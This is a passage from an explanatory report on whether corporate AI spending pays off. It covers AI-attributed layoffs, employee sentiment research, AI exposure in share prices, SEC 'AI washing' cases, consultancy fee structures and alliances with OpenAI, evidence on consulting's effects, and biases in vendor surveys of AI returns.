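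Block, the payments company behind Cash App, is the best-known exception. Its share price jumped after it cut nearly half its staff and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that "intelligence tools" had changed how to run a company. The San Mateo Daily Journal notes that Block's profit was already growing, so investors had little reason to read the layoffs as a sign of distress. They may have believed Dorsey about AI, or thought that Block had too many employees.

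Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives some idea of how common it had become by October to blame layoffs on AI. A company may do so because software now does the work, because it needs the money for AI, or because it wants to avoid mentioning falling sales. Ma found that some companies cut staff to free up capital before investing in AI, and in those cases AI can't yet have replaced anyone.

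Wider employment figures give some reason to doubt that companies have replaced people with AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has been fairly stable, and that firms that adopted enterprise AI increased their employment by 10% over the next two years. Some companies may still have replaced people with AI while others hired.

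Ma also found that announcements of AI investment and AI layoffs became more frequent at the same time, and took this as evidence that companies treat job cuts as part of their AI strategy. But both would have become more frequent after 2022 even if different companies were making them, because AI had become a common subject in company announcements of all kinds. The evidence would be stronger if investing in AI made a company more likely to announce layoffs than similar companies that had not invested.

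### Does staff discontent make AI less productive?

Ma attributes the missing gains to layoffs making employees afraid of AI, and says frightened employees use it badly. The team analysed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, and found that comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general. Job security was the most negative subject. Employees' sentiment towards AI was strongly associated with their company's productivity. Management's tone in about 10,000 earnings-call transcripts was consistently optimistic and had no significant relation to productivity.

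Ma and team members Yuye Ding, Jun Wu and Yucheng Yang published the working paper *Tracking Artificial Intelligence Sentiment in the US Labor Market* in April 2026. Their tracker covers more than 3,200 firms, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*. In that interview, Ma says negative sentiment "is hurting productivity", a causal claim that an association can't support.

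Causation could run the other way. When a company's sales fall, its sales per employee drop, it cuts jobs, and its remaining staff have good reason to complain. A poor AI tool could also cause both the low sales per employee and the complaints. Some of the reviewers doubted that AI improved productivity, and if they were right, their employer needs better software or fewer licences more than better morale.

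Ma's team found that sentiment towards AI dropped sharply when companies announced AI layoffs. Given the timing, the layoffs probably caused the drop, but this doesn't show that the drop then reduced output. To test whether it did, a company could introduce the same tool at all its sites and guarantee jobs at a random half of them. Without an experiment, researchers could compare companies that had similar earlier sales and cut the same share of staff, only some of which blamed AI.

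The reviews are also an uneven record. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) describes a separate analysis that found 4,278 reviews discussing AI at S&P 500 companies between January 2024 and June 2026. That is an average of fewer than nine per company, all from people who chose to write one. Human Resources Director's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* reports that Glassdoor's economists found the positive share of AI-related reviews fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, though many of the people who mentioned AI in 2019 probably built it for a living.

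Still, the fear is probably real. Cai's *Mixed Signals* found more concern about job insecurity and worse ratings of chief executives at companies highly exposed to generative AI after ChatGPT's release.

Near-universal optimism could explain the result for managers more simply than ignorance of what staff are going through. In the St. Louis Fed's transcripts, 95% of sentences about AI described productivity as rising. If nearly every executive is optimistic, optimism can't distinguish productive companies from unproductive ones, even if some executives have good reasons for it.

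### Why exposure to AI raised share prices

Investors paid more for some companies because of AI. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) used AI to classify which work tasks generative AI could affect, then combined the results into an exposure score for each occupation and firm. After ChatGPT's release, the shares of highly exposed firms rose by about 5% relative to those of firms with low exposure, according to the summary in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). The effect was stronger for firms with valuable data.

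Borri and colleagues instead measured exposure by how closely each company's share price moved with a weekly index of growth in AI use. They built the index from OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to more than 400 language models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed the least exposed fifth by 0.60 percentage points a week, or about 31 points a year before compounding. Leaving out the weeks in which leading developers released major models reduced the gap to 0.34 points a week. The gap was 0.35 points when they allowed for movements in semiconductor shares, so the boom in chipmakers did not explain all of it.

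These results are consistent with the weak reactions to announcements. Researchers calculate exposure from a company's jobs or its share price, so the company can't raise it by issuing a press release. ChatGPT also surprised almost everyone, and investors had to revalue many companies at once. A company that announces an AI project in 2026 tells investors something they had probably assumed, and also that the project will cost money.

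Exposure to AI can also hurt a company. An accounting firm might use AI to prepare tax returns with fewer employees, or it might lose clients to cheaper software. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) finds that investors distinguished between business models in reacting to news about AI agents in early 2026. Around 24 February, trading volume roughly doubled for shares of service vendors and for the control group, but this attention led to strongly negative returns in only some cases.

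Neither study of exposure measures a return on AI projects. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and Borri and colleagues acknowledge that investors may simply have been revising their expectations during a period of rapid change. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's language-model use, and developers are probably overrepresented among its customers.

### AI washing

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over such claims in March 2024. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app.

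| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have the AI capabilities it claimed | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto | Its product eliminated the need for human order-taking | Most orders needed human help, and its early units ran on another company's technology | SEC order, no fine |
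| Nate | Its AI completed customers' purchases | Contractors completed them by hand, and almost none were automated | Civil and criminal fraud charges against the founder |

The fines are small compared with what a convincing AI claim could bring in. If a company had a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected cost of a $225,000 penalty would be $11,250. The authorities said Nate raised more than $40 million from investors. The threat of prison is a much stronger deterrent, and each of the two criminal counts against Nate's founder carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

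False claims may also make borrowing cheaper. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026), a study of China, cites Liu and Li's finding that symbolic statements about AI substantially helped companies get bank loans. Its explanation is that outsiders can't easily assess the technology, so a company often loses little by exaggerating.

In all four American cases, the technology did not exist or did much less than the company claimed. Most corporate AI projects do not involve this kind of false claim. An executive who buys a real chatbot, never measures the return and predicts large productivity gains may mislead investors just as badly, but it would be hard to prove that the prediction was a lie. Enforcement against AI washing therefore does little to make companies measure their returns.

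### Doubts about returns and the falls in AI shares

In August 2025 technology shares fell after publicity for an MIT report, the source of the claim that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI. Axios' *MIT study on AI profits rattles tech investors* (2025) points out that investors were also waiting for a speech by the Federal Reserve chair, after a long rally and in a season when markets are often volatile. The report may have caused some of the selling, but investors were already nervous.

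Some share-price falls have had little to do with whether AI works. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares the market's response to two Chinese language models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026. Shares in Zhipu AI, a rival Chinese developer, fell by 35.1% around the release of Kimi K3, while Alibaba and Tencent, which have large AI laboratories but also many other businesses, had no significant losses. Other news also affected prices in the same days, according to the paper. Even so, the pattern fits fear of competition better than loss of faith in the technology.

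By May 2026, investors had a lot of expected profit to lose. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion in AI-related capital spending for the year. They found signs of a bubble in parts of the industry, including private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects. The largest listed infrastructure companies had much more revenue and profit to support their share prices.

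AI-related shares then fell between October and December 2026. Doubts about returns played a part, but no one can tell from share prices alone how large a part. In a standard valuation formula, a share is worth next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the return investors require and the rate at which cash flow grows. With a cash flow of 5, a required return of 9% and growth of 4%, the share is worth 5 / (0.09 − 0.04) = 100. If investors become less optimistic about AI and expect growth of 3%, the price falls to 83. It also falls to 83 if they still expect 4% growth but require a return of 10%, because borrowing has become more expensive or the investment seems riskier.

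The companies whose shares fall most are also usually sellers of AI, and price cuts that hurt them can benefit their customers. In the earlier example, a company spent $450,000 on a chatbot that brought in $540,000, an ROI of 20%. If competition between suppliers cut the cost to $360,000, the ROI would rise to 50%, even as the suppliers' shares fell.

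## How consultancies sell and price AI programmes, and whether clients gain

Many large companies that buy software for an AI project also hire a consultancy to decide where to use AI, run the first trials and train staff. The consultancy's fee counts as a cost in calculating the project's return on investment, and the consultancy's advice affects how much the company spends on everything else.

### From diagnosis to follow-on work

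Suppose an insurer hires a consultancy to bring AI into its claims department. The consultants begin with a diagnosis, spending several weeks interviewing managers, following claims through the department and estimating what AI could save. The diagnosis succeeds if the chief executive accepts the report. Nobody can tell yet whether the estimate is right, and the consultancy is paid either way. It also has a reason to estimate high, because a low figure might end the engagement.

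The consultants then draw up a list of possible uses, ranked by value and difficulty. The insurer's managers choose from it, but they rely mostly on the consultants' figures. If their first choice turns out badly, they have still paid for the list, and the consultancy can suggest the next item on it.

In the pilot, a few dozen claims handlers try the tool for perhaps three months. The insurer could define success by recording what a claim costs before the tool arrives, but its advisers may not do this unless asked. 李 (2026), in *方法论没有死，价格死了*, cites a survey by TSIA, an industry association for technology and services companies, in which fewer than 10% of firms recorded a client's baseline before a project and 71% claimed more value than they delivered. Without a baseline, the people who ran a pilot usually judge whether it worked. If it fails, the insurer still pays the consultancy for its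 time and the model developer for its tokens.

A wider rollout costs much more, because somebody has to connect the tool to the insurer's claims database, payment system and security controls. The contract may define success as a working system delivered on time, which the supplier can achieve without saving the insurer anything. The rollout may also need more work than the client expected. Julie Sweet of Accenture said that at least half of the firm's advanced AI projects also require a data project, according to Constellation Research's *Accenture says advanced AI is so pervasive it won’t break it out* (2025). The data work may be worthwhile, but an insurer that leaves it out of the original budget will overestimate its ROI.

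A consultancy can report how many staff attended its training and how many now use the AI tool, but those figures don't show whether the training helped the client, for example by reducing the cost of handling an insurance claim. The consultancy is paid for the courses even if staff go back to their old way of working.

A consultancy can win follow-on work whether its AI project succeeds or fails. If an insurer's claims became cheaper to process, the consultancy can propose the same project for another department. If they didn't, it can propose redesigning the department around the tool. Christoph Schweizer, BCG's chief executive, says AI must be "built into redesigned processes" to deliver sustained results. That is plausible, but it gives an adviser an explanation for almost any failure. The insurer can protect itself by agreeing with the consultancy, before the redesign, what result would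 persuade them both to stop.

Consultancies risk losing future work if their projects fail, but this disciplines them less when nobody has measured the result, and a large organisation may already have moved the executive who approved the project to another job. OpenAI now sells a similar service. OpenAI (2026) describes a typical engagement in which it starts with a diagnosis, chooses a few processes with the client's managers, and then has its engineers build systems inside the client's organisation.

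Some consulting contracts include targets. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) reports how 37 current and former consultants said success was measured on their projects. Cost reduction was the most common measure (39%), followed by revenue growth (26%) and profit margins (23%). A notable share of projects had no formal measure. The sample is small, but most of the consultants were senior enough to know their contracts' terms.

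### Fixed and outcome-based fees

Consultancies have traditionally charged by the hour or set a fixed fee for an agreed piece of work. Suppose the insurer can choose between a fixed fee of $4 million and an outcome-based fee of $2 million plus 20% of its savings. If the savings are S million dollars, the consultancy earns more from the outcome-based fee when

2 + 0.2 × S > 4,

which means savings of more than $10 million.

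| Insurer's savings | Fixed fee | Outcome-based fee | Insurer's net gain, fixed fee | Insurer's net gain, outcome-based fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4m | $2m | −$4m | −$2m |
| $5m | $4m | $3m | $1m | $2m |
| $10m | $4m | $4m | $6m | $6m |
| $20m | $4m | $6m | $16m | $14m |

Under the outcome-based fee, the consultancy still earns $2 million if the project saves nothing, so it bears only part of the risk. Its choice of fee can also show how much it trusts its own diagnosis. If it has predicted savings of $30 million, the outcome-based fee should bring it $8 million. A consultancy that insists on the fixed $4 million either doubts its prediction or badly wants to avoid the risk.

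Under the outcome-based fee, the two sides have to agree on how to count savings. Suppose the claims department cost $100 million last year and $88 million this year. The consultancy counts $12 million of savings and asks for a fee of $4.4 million. The insurer replies that costs would have fallen to $95 million anyway because mild weather reduced the number of claims. That leaves savings of $7 million and a fee of $3.4 million. If the insurer also subtracts $3 million for tokens and licences, the fee drops to $2.8 million. The parties could also disagree about whether an hour saved counts if the payroll stays the same.

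The two sides can settle some of these disputes with better records, but not all of them. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026), in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, distinguish measuring a result from attributing it to the consultant. An insurer can use software to record exactly how long each claim took, but it can't work out from those records how much of the improvement came from the consultants and how much from the weather, a new manager or simpler claims.

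In their model, the client can't see how hard the consultant works and has to judge from two imperfect signals, the outcome and the consultant's reported inputs, such as hours. The best contract gives more weight to the more reliable signal:

weight on outcome / weight on inputs = noise in inputs / noise in outcome.

Noise here means the variance in a signal that is unrelated to the consultant's effort. Noise in the outcome is the sum of measurement error and the effect of outside events. If both are 6 and the noise in the inputs is also 6, the ratio of input noise to outcome noise is 6 / 12, and the outcome gets one-third of the weight. Perfect measurement would raise the ratio to 6 / 6 and the outcome's weight to one-half. Measurement can't raise the weight further, because outside events still affect the outcome.

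Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that many AI contracts should permanently combine a base fee with a variable part. A trial that gives the tool to some randomly chosen teams and not to others can make it easier to tell how much of a result is due to the tool, though many projects can't be run that way. Accenture gave Brynjolfsson's laboratory at Stanford University a general donation, and discussions with three of its executives helped inspire Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos's model. The two economists' conclusion isn't especially flattering to consultancies, since it rules out a pure outcome-based fee for much of the strategy work they sell.

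AI also makes hourly billing less informative. With an AI tool, a consultant may produce in an afternoon an analysis that used to take a team two weeks, and the client can't tell from the slides how much work went into them. Under a fixed fee, the consultancy keeps the savings unless a competitor offers a lower price, while under an hourly fee it earns less as it works faster.

Outcome-based fees work best for narrow tasks with a clear result. Salesforce, for example, sells a customer-service agent and charges the client only when it resolves an issue without human help. This makes it fairly simple to attribute the result to the agent, although the client still has to check that closed cases were actually solved. A consultancy that reorganises a whole insurer has no comparable single result to charge for.

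Even so, McKinsey uses outcome-based fees widely. Michael Birshan, who leads the firm in the UK, Ireland and Israel, told reporters in November 2025 that they made up about a quarter of its global fees. Kate Smaje, the firm's head of technology and AI, put the share at 20% in Business Insider's *AI is reshaping how McKinsey makes money*, and she expects it to rise. An unnamed source in City AM's *AI is driving McKinsey’s business model and talent overhaul* put it at roughly a third. McKinsey publishes no accounts that would confirm any of these figures.

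McKinsey also stands to lose less than the full quarter of its fees that is linked to results. Birshan described these fees as mostly dependent on performance, with some fixed costs remaining. If, for example, 60% of each such fee depended on results, 15% of the firm's total fees would be at risk.

Smaje says that McKinsey typically measures success with a scorecard that includes investor targets, revenue or profit goals within a set time, operational measures and customer satisfaction. Profit is the closest of these to what the client's owners want, but it can also rise because of a price increase or a weak competitor. Changes in an operational measure, such as the time spent per claim, are easier to attribute to AI but may not affect profit. Combining the measures may be a sensible compromise, but it also gives the consultancy several ways to earn its bonus, so the client needs to know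 how much each one counts.

In January 2026 McKinsey and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, launched the Amazon McKinsey Group. McKinsey says the group ties its commercial model to outcomes and aims for projects worth at least $1 billion to a client. McKinsey gives the example of a carmaker that cut its inventory by 60% and correctly forecast demand for particular versions of its vehicles 85% of the time. The example leaves out the carmaker's earlier forecasting accuracy, the project's cost and its effect on profit. TechInformed points out that McKinsey did not disclose how the group validates results, what its contracts require or how the two companies share revenue.

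Outcome-based fees remain rare elsewhere. 李 reports that they average 3% of professional-services revenue in TSIA's data and more than half of the organisations earn nothing from them. The research firm HFS found in mid-2026 that 76% of corporate buyers were open to fees that depended on outcomes or shared gains, but only 5% had signed such a contract. Thomas Lah of TSIA advises sellers to avoid such fees unless they know their own costs, have agreed with the client what "done" means, and know what the client spends on the task.

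Many clients apparently can't supply the last of these numbers, and some may not want to. An executive who hires a consultancy to make a decision look legitimate gains little from a contract that would later prove the decision wrong. A fixed fee with no baseline suits both that executive and the consultancy, even when an outcome-based fee would be better for shareholders.

### How much consultancies earn from AI

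Accenture published the most detailed figures. Between 2023 and December 2025 it signed contracts worth about $11.5 billion for "advanced AI". These covered 11,000 projects, an average of about $1 million each, and had brought in $4.8 billion of revenue by then. Advanced AI meant generative AI, AI agents and AI that controls physical machines, and excluded data work and older kinds of AI.

Advanced AI brought Accenture about $1.1 billion, or 6% of its revenue, in the last quarter for which it published separate AI figures, according to Sri's *Accenture CEO Signals End To Separate AI Metric Disclosure*. Advanced AI bookings that quarter were $2.2 billion, nearly double the level a year earlier. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said that reporting AI separately had become less meaningful because it was now part of nearly everything the firm did.

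She has a point, because if a $50 million project to replace an insurer's computer systems includes one AI agent, Accenture could count all of the contract as AI, or almost none of it. But only 1,300 of its 9,000 clients were using Accenture for advanced AI when the disclosures ended, which is hard to reconcile with AI being in nearly everything. Accenture can also still tell which clients are new to AI. *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that more than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with the firm in the year to August 2026. Investors can no longer see whether those clients went on to spend much.

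The last AI bookings and revenue figures Accenture published were its best, so an obvious slump doesn't explain why it stopped publishing them. The figures couldn't have shown whether clients gained, because bookings are what clients agreed to pay and revenue is what they have paid so far. Both include spending on useless projects as well as profitable ones.

BCG's revenue rose from $13.5 billion in 2024 to $14.4 billion in 2025. BCG attributed 25% of its 2025 revenue, about $3.6 billion, to AI services, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026). BCG (2026) also gives a figure of 40% for "AI- and tech-focused services", a broader category that includes other technology work. City AM left out "tech" in its headline, *AI-focused services make up 40 per cent of BCG’s 2025 revenue*.

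The confusion has two other sources. BCG's statement also gives 25% as the growth rate of its AI services. The Miami Herald's *AI is forcing McKinsey, BCG, Bain to rethink consulting fees* reports that Schweizer had earlier forecast that AI would provide roughly 20% of revenue in 2024 and 40% by 2026. Someone who remembers the forecast could easily think BCG had reached its target a year early.

The two 25% figures are consistent. If BCG's AI services grew by 25% to $3.6 billion, they brought in $2.9 billion in 2024, or 21% of that year's revenue, close to Schweizer's forecast. AI would then account for about four-fifths of BCG's growth in 2025, and the rest of its business would have grown by less than 2%. That would give BCG a strong commercial reason to recommend AI, whether or not its advice is right.

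BCG defines AI services less precisely than Accenture does, so its 25% can't be fairly compared with Accenture's 6%. McKinsey's AI revenue is even harder to establish. StrategyU's *The strategy consulting industry in 2026* reports that the last total revenue McKinsey published was $16 billion, for 2023.

### Alliances with model developers

In February 2026 OpenAI announced its Frontier Alliances, multi-year partnerships with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini built around Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), McKinsey and BCG will help clients decide where to start and how to reorganise their work, while Accenture and Capgemini will also connect Frontier to clients' data and systems. Each consultancy is training teams that OpenAI will certify, and in return gets technical support, insight into OpenAI's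 plans and access to its product and research staff.

Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* that the consultancies will also help sell Frontier. According to TechInformed, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told CNBC that the company chose consultancies because they already have close relationships with the businesses it wants to reach. Those relationships are valuable to OpenAI partly because clients trust the consultancies' advice.

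All four consultancies had already made deals with OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI*. BCG announced a partnership with Google Cloud on AI agents two months after joining the alliance. The consultancies also earn money by installing software from companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow, whose products Frontier could replace.

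A consultancy that partners with several AI developers is less likely to favour one of them, but it still has a financial interest in clients buying AI. An insurer, for example, might be better off with a simpler claims form, or with an ordinary chatbot licence and no consultants, but a consultancy with certified AI teams to keep busy would lose money by recommending either.

Some partnerships create more direct incentives. IBM has agreed to sell OpenAI's products jointly with OpenAI and to commit to a sales target, according to Forrester's *IBM Validates OpenAI’s Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy*. IBM also told Forrester that at least 40% of its consulting revenue is associated with a partner. AWS offers its business-advisory partners funding that can go towards assessing clients and redesigning their processes. A client may therefore pay less for an assessment, but a cloud provider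 is then helping to fund the advice on how much cloud computing to buy.

Model developers have also begun to compete with consultancies. In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls, with more than $4 billion of investment. It agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 specialists. Anthropic had announced a similar services company shortly before, according to CRN's *OpenAI Debuts $4B AI Services Company As Rival Anthropic Builds Its Own*.

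The consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company invested in OpenAI's new consulting arm, even though it will do some of the work they already sell. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) offers a generous explanation, that the consultancies will learn about OpenAI's technology and plans and can share this with clients. It also offers a cynical one, that OpenAI persuaded them to help fund their own replacement. They may also have judged that OpenAI would build the business with or without them.

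Axios reports that the investors get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and that their profits are capped. If the consultancies have the same terms, one more client will usually make little difference to their return, so the stake creates a smaller conflict of interest than ordinary shares would. The fees for installing OpenAI's technology are probably a greater temptation, because they grow with every project.

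In its announcements of the alliances and the deployment business, OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of each consultancy's stake, or whether any partner receives commissions or discounts, has a sales target, or must tell clients about these arrangements. Forrester, which evaluates AI consultancies for corporate buyers, calls the Frontier partnership "vaguely defined" and still "a bit of a mystery". Clients may learn more in private contracts if they know to ask.

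The ties can also help clients. A certified engineer with access to OpenAI's staff may solve a problem faster than an independent one, and early knowledge of a new model could stop a client from building something that will soon be obsolete. These advantages matter most after a company has decided to buy, and they don't make the consultancy a better judge of whether the company should buy.

### Whether consulting helps

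Consultants could have all these incentives and still make their clients better off. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly chose which companies would receive consulting. *Does Management Matter?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013), the best-known of these, studied large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 plants. They stayed at 14 of them for another four months to help managers adopt better routines, such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines before they broke.

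Productivity at the 14 plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the control plants. When researchers returned about nine years after the experiment, the 14 plants had dropped roughly half of the new practices but were still better managed than the control plants. Both groups had received a diagnosis, so the gain came from putting the advice into practice.

The textile-plant experiment is good evidence that consultants can help badly run factories adopt methods that are known to work. It is weaker evidence about AI, because consultants are often still finding out what works there. A large insurer also keeps better records than the textile plants did, so it has less to gain from basic management methods. The record-keeping may be the part of the experiment most relevant to AI, since an adviser who made the insurer track the cost of each claim could help it even if the AI tool failed.

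In Mexico, Miriam Bruhn, Dean Karlan and Antoinette Schoar (2018) ran an experiment with 432 small and medium-sized companies. Eighty received a year of consulting and 282 formed a control group, according to Kellogg Insight. The remaining 70 were offered a consultant but did not receive one. After a year, the companies offered a consultant had higher productivity and a higher return on assets than the control group. The average company that received consulting later increased its staff by 57%.

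Innovation Growth Lab notes that the companies improved in many different ways and that no single practice helped them all. This supports tailoring advice to each client. But the consultants worked with small firms on whatever the owner needed, whereas an AI consultancy starts with a technology and looks for places to use it, and its typical client already has professional managers.

Bijnens and colleagues studied companies much more like the clients of McKinsey or BCG. Belgian firms must tell the tax authorities how much they sell to each other Belgian firm, so the researchers could see every sizeable payment to ten large strategy consultancies between 2002 and 2023. They identified 296 firms that suddenly began to spend heavily on consulting. The average client spent about €600,000 in the first year, or 3% of its wage bill.

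The researchers compared each group of clients with a "synthetic" control group, a weighted mix of firms that had never hired these consultancies and had followed a similar path for the previous four years. Over the five years from the start of the project, value added per worker was 3.6% higher at clients than in the control group, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 7%. Revenue per worker was 5.8% higher. The gains grew over time and were larger at firms that started out less productive.

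Clients didn't become more profitable, however. Their profitability fell slightly at first, then returned to about where it would otherwise have been. Wages rose by 2.7%, which absorbed much of the gain in productivity. The average client therefore had a measured gain in productivity but no clear return for its owners, although there may have been a return too small to detect.

The Belgian figures may also overstate or understate what the consultants achieved. A company often hires consultants when it has a new chief executive or is about to restructure, and either could raise productivity without them. Choosing a control group with a similar past can't rule this out, as Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge. They needed four years of data after each project, so the latest projects they studied began in 2019, before companies could buy generative AI. They also left out Deloitte, EY, KPMG and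 PwC, which do a lot of technology work.

Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) found the opposite relationship in English hospitals. Across 120 National Health Service hospital trusts over four years, those that spent more on management consultants tended to be less efficient. Struggling hospitals probably have more reason to call in consultants, so inefficiency may have caused some of the spending. The study is still a reason to doubt that the Indian results apply to large public organisations, where managers have less freedom to change prices, staff or services.

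All four studies concern general management advice, so they do not show whether an AI programme will pay. The two experiments show that consulting can work, and the Belgian study suggests that it often brings modest gains in rich countries. An AI programme also has software and computing costs, and the consultancy may have a commercial tie to the supplier. A company would therefore need evidence from AI projects before expecting gains of 3.6%, let alone 17%.

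### The argument of The Big Con

The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that large consultancies earn far more than their advice is worth. They say consultancies often have conflicts of interest, take little responsibility for failure and leave governments and companies less able to do the work themselves.

The Belgian study contradicts one version of this criticism, that consultants help owners and managers take money from workers. Wages rose at client firms, and workers' share of value added didn't fall, though dismissals increased slightly. Bijnens and colleagues also asked 70 academics and the 37 consultants about the purpose of consulting. Among the academics, 45% agreed that companies usually hire consultants to cut costs and shift money from workers to managers and shareholders, compared with 10% of the consultants. One consultant objected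 that people treat consulting as "one monolithic thing" and overemphasise cost-cutting.

The evidence is less reassuring on whether consultants are worth their fees. Clients produced more per worker without becoming more profitable, so the workers and the consultants may have received most of the benefit. Among the consultants, 52% also agreed that consulting mainly helps managers carry out and legitimise tough decisions they want to make anyway, as did 64% of academics. A company that hires consultants for this purpose may get the help it wanted, but that help won't show up as a return on an AI project.

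Clients that had become dependent on consultants would be expected to keep hiring them, but most of the Belgian firms did not. Fewer than 40% were still buying from the consultancies a year after the project began, and about 20% after two years. But Bijnens and colleagues looked only at firms whose spending had suddenly jumped, which left out a small group that used consultants all the time. The firms in that group were extremely large and often partly public, the kind of client that Mazzucato and Collington worry about most. The researchers also excluded government bodies.

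Dependence on the consultancy could be a greater problem with AI than with a traditional strategy project. An insurer can keep using a new organisation chart after the consultants leave, but an AI agent needs testing whenever its model, its data or the insurer's rules change. If only the consultancy knows how to test the agent, the insurer will have to keep paying the consultancy, and its own staff won't be able to tell whether the agent still works.

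## How surveys by advisers and vendors produce headline figures

Many of the figures executives see before they approve an AI budget come from surveys, often published by companies that sell AI or advice about it. Such a company can produce a figure that helps it sell, without falsifying anything, by choosing whom to survey, how to word the questions and how to define success.

### From questionnaire to sales argument

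In McKinsey's 2026 survey, for example, Tinkoff and colleagues recruited 1,719 people in 97 countries, who filled in an online questionnaire between 4 May and 8 June. The respondents themselves judged AI's effects on their organisations. Of the 1,521 whose organisations regularly used AI, Tinkoff and colleagues singled out 92 "AI high performers", who reported a large effect on EBIT.

McKinsey then compared the practices of the 92 high performers with those of the other 1,429. High performers were more likely to have redesigned their workflows, to have a "transformation office" that removes obstacles to AI projects, and to spend more than 15% of their technology budget on AI. Tara Balakrishnan, a co-author, concludes that every organisation needs to build "a repeatable capability" for turning tools and pilots into new ways of working, and McKinsey sells help with building one.

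McKinsey also chose which practices to ask about, so high performers can stand out only on those. If their real advantage was a simple product range or a few excellent engineers, the survey would miss it.

The definition of a high performer also affects the message. With the threshold at 5% of EBIT, about 94% of respondents fall short and might need advice. If any effect on EBIT had been enough, 37% would have qualified, and the potential market for consulting would have looked smaller.

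Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) has a similar structure. Its survey findings lead to a chapter with six recommendations, including "Build governance before scale" and "Pursue strategic reinvention". Deloitte sells consulting on both. The advice may be good, but a survey of this kind can't show that following it improves a company's results.

### Why comparing leaders with the rest proves little

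A practice can be much more common among successful companies without helping any of them. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI, and 200 of them are well managed. Each well-managed company has a 20% chance of a large return from AI and an 80% chance of having a transformation office. Each of the other 800 has a 2.5% chance of a large return and a 20% chance of having an office. The office has no effect on the return.

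| | Leaders | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Well-managed companies | 40 | 160 |
| Remaining companies | 20 | 780 |
| Total | 60 | 940 |
| Number with a transformation office | 36 | 284 |
| Share with a transformation office | 60% | 30% |

Leaders make up 6% of the companies, the same share as in McKinsey's survey, and are twice as likely as the others to have a transformation office. A consultancy could truthfully publish that comparison, but a company that set one up because of it would gain nothing.

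Success can also come before the practice. A company that earns a lot from AI has good reason to give it a larger budget, and its chief executive will gladly champion it. McKinsey's *AI transformers versus tinkerers*, about an earlier edition of the survey, suggests that "bold moves can yield big results". As evidence, it reports that half of the high performers expected AI to transform their business within three years, more than three and a half times the share of other companies. But this figure measures what companies expected rather than what they did, and companies that had already done well from AI would naturally expect more from it.

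The same person also rates both the result and the practices. An executive who is proud of the AI programme may report a large effect on profit and say that senior leaders show "true ownership" of it, though a colleague might disagree. High performers also more often have a defined process for measuring AI's impact, but a company without one would struggle to attribute 5% of its EBIT to AI even if AI had produced it.

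Nearly three-quarters of the high performers (about 68) had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, as had a quarter of the other respondents (about 357). Only 16% of these roughly 425 respondents were high performers, compared with about 2% of those whose organisations had not redesigned their workflows. These estimates ignore the weights that McKinsey gives to different countries. The association is strong, but an equally accurate summary would have been that five out of six organisations that redesigned their workflows did not get a large return.

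McKinsey could run a better test with data it already has. Tinkoff and colleagues mention in a footnote that 552 people answered the survey in both 2025 and 2026, and that they checked this group's answers against those of the whole sample. They could also have checked whether, among respondents who reported no effect on EBIT in 2025, those whose organisations had already redesigned their workflows were more likely to report an effect in 2026. Better management could still explain a difference, but the redesign would have come before the reported effect.

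### The claim that 95% got no return

A survey that reports failure can also help sell something. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (July 2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" from $30–40 billion of spending on generative AI. They produced the report with Project NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab and develops infrastructure for AI agents.

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

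The report's only data resembling the 95% figure appear in a chart about AI tools built for a particular task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had investigated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had "successfully implemented" one. The figures for general-purpose language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, were 80%, 50% and 40%.

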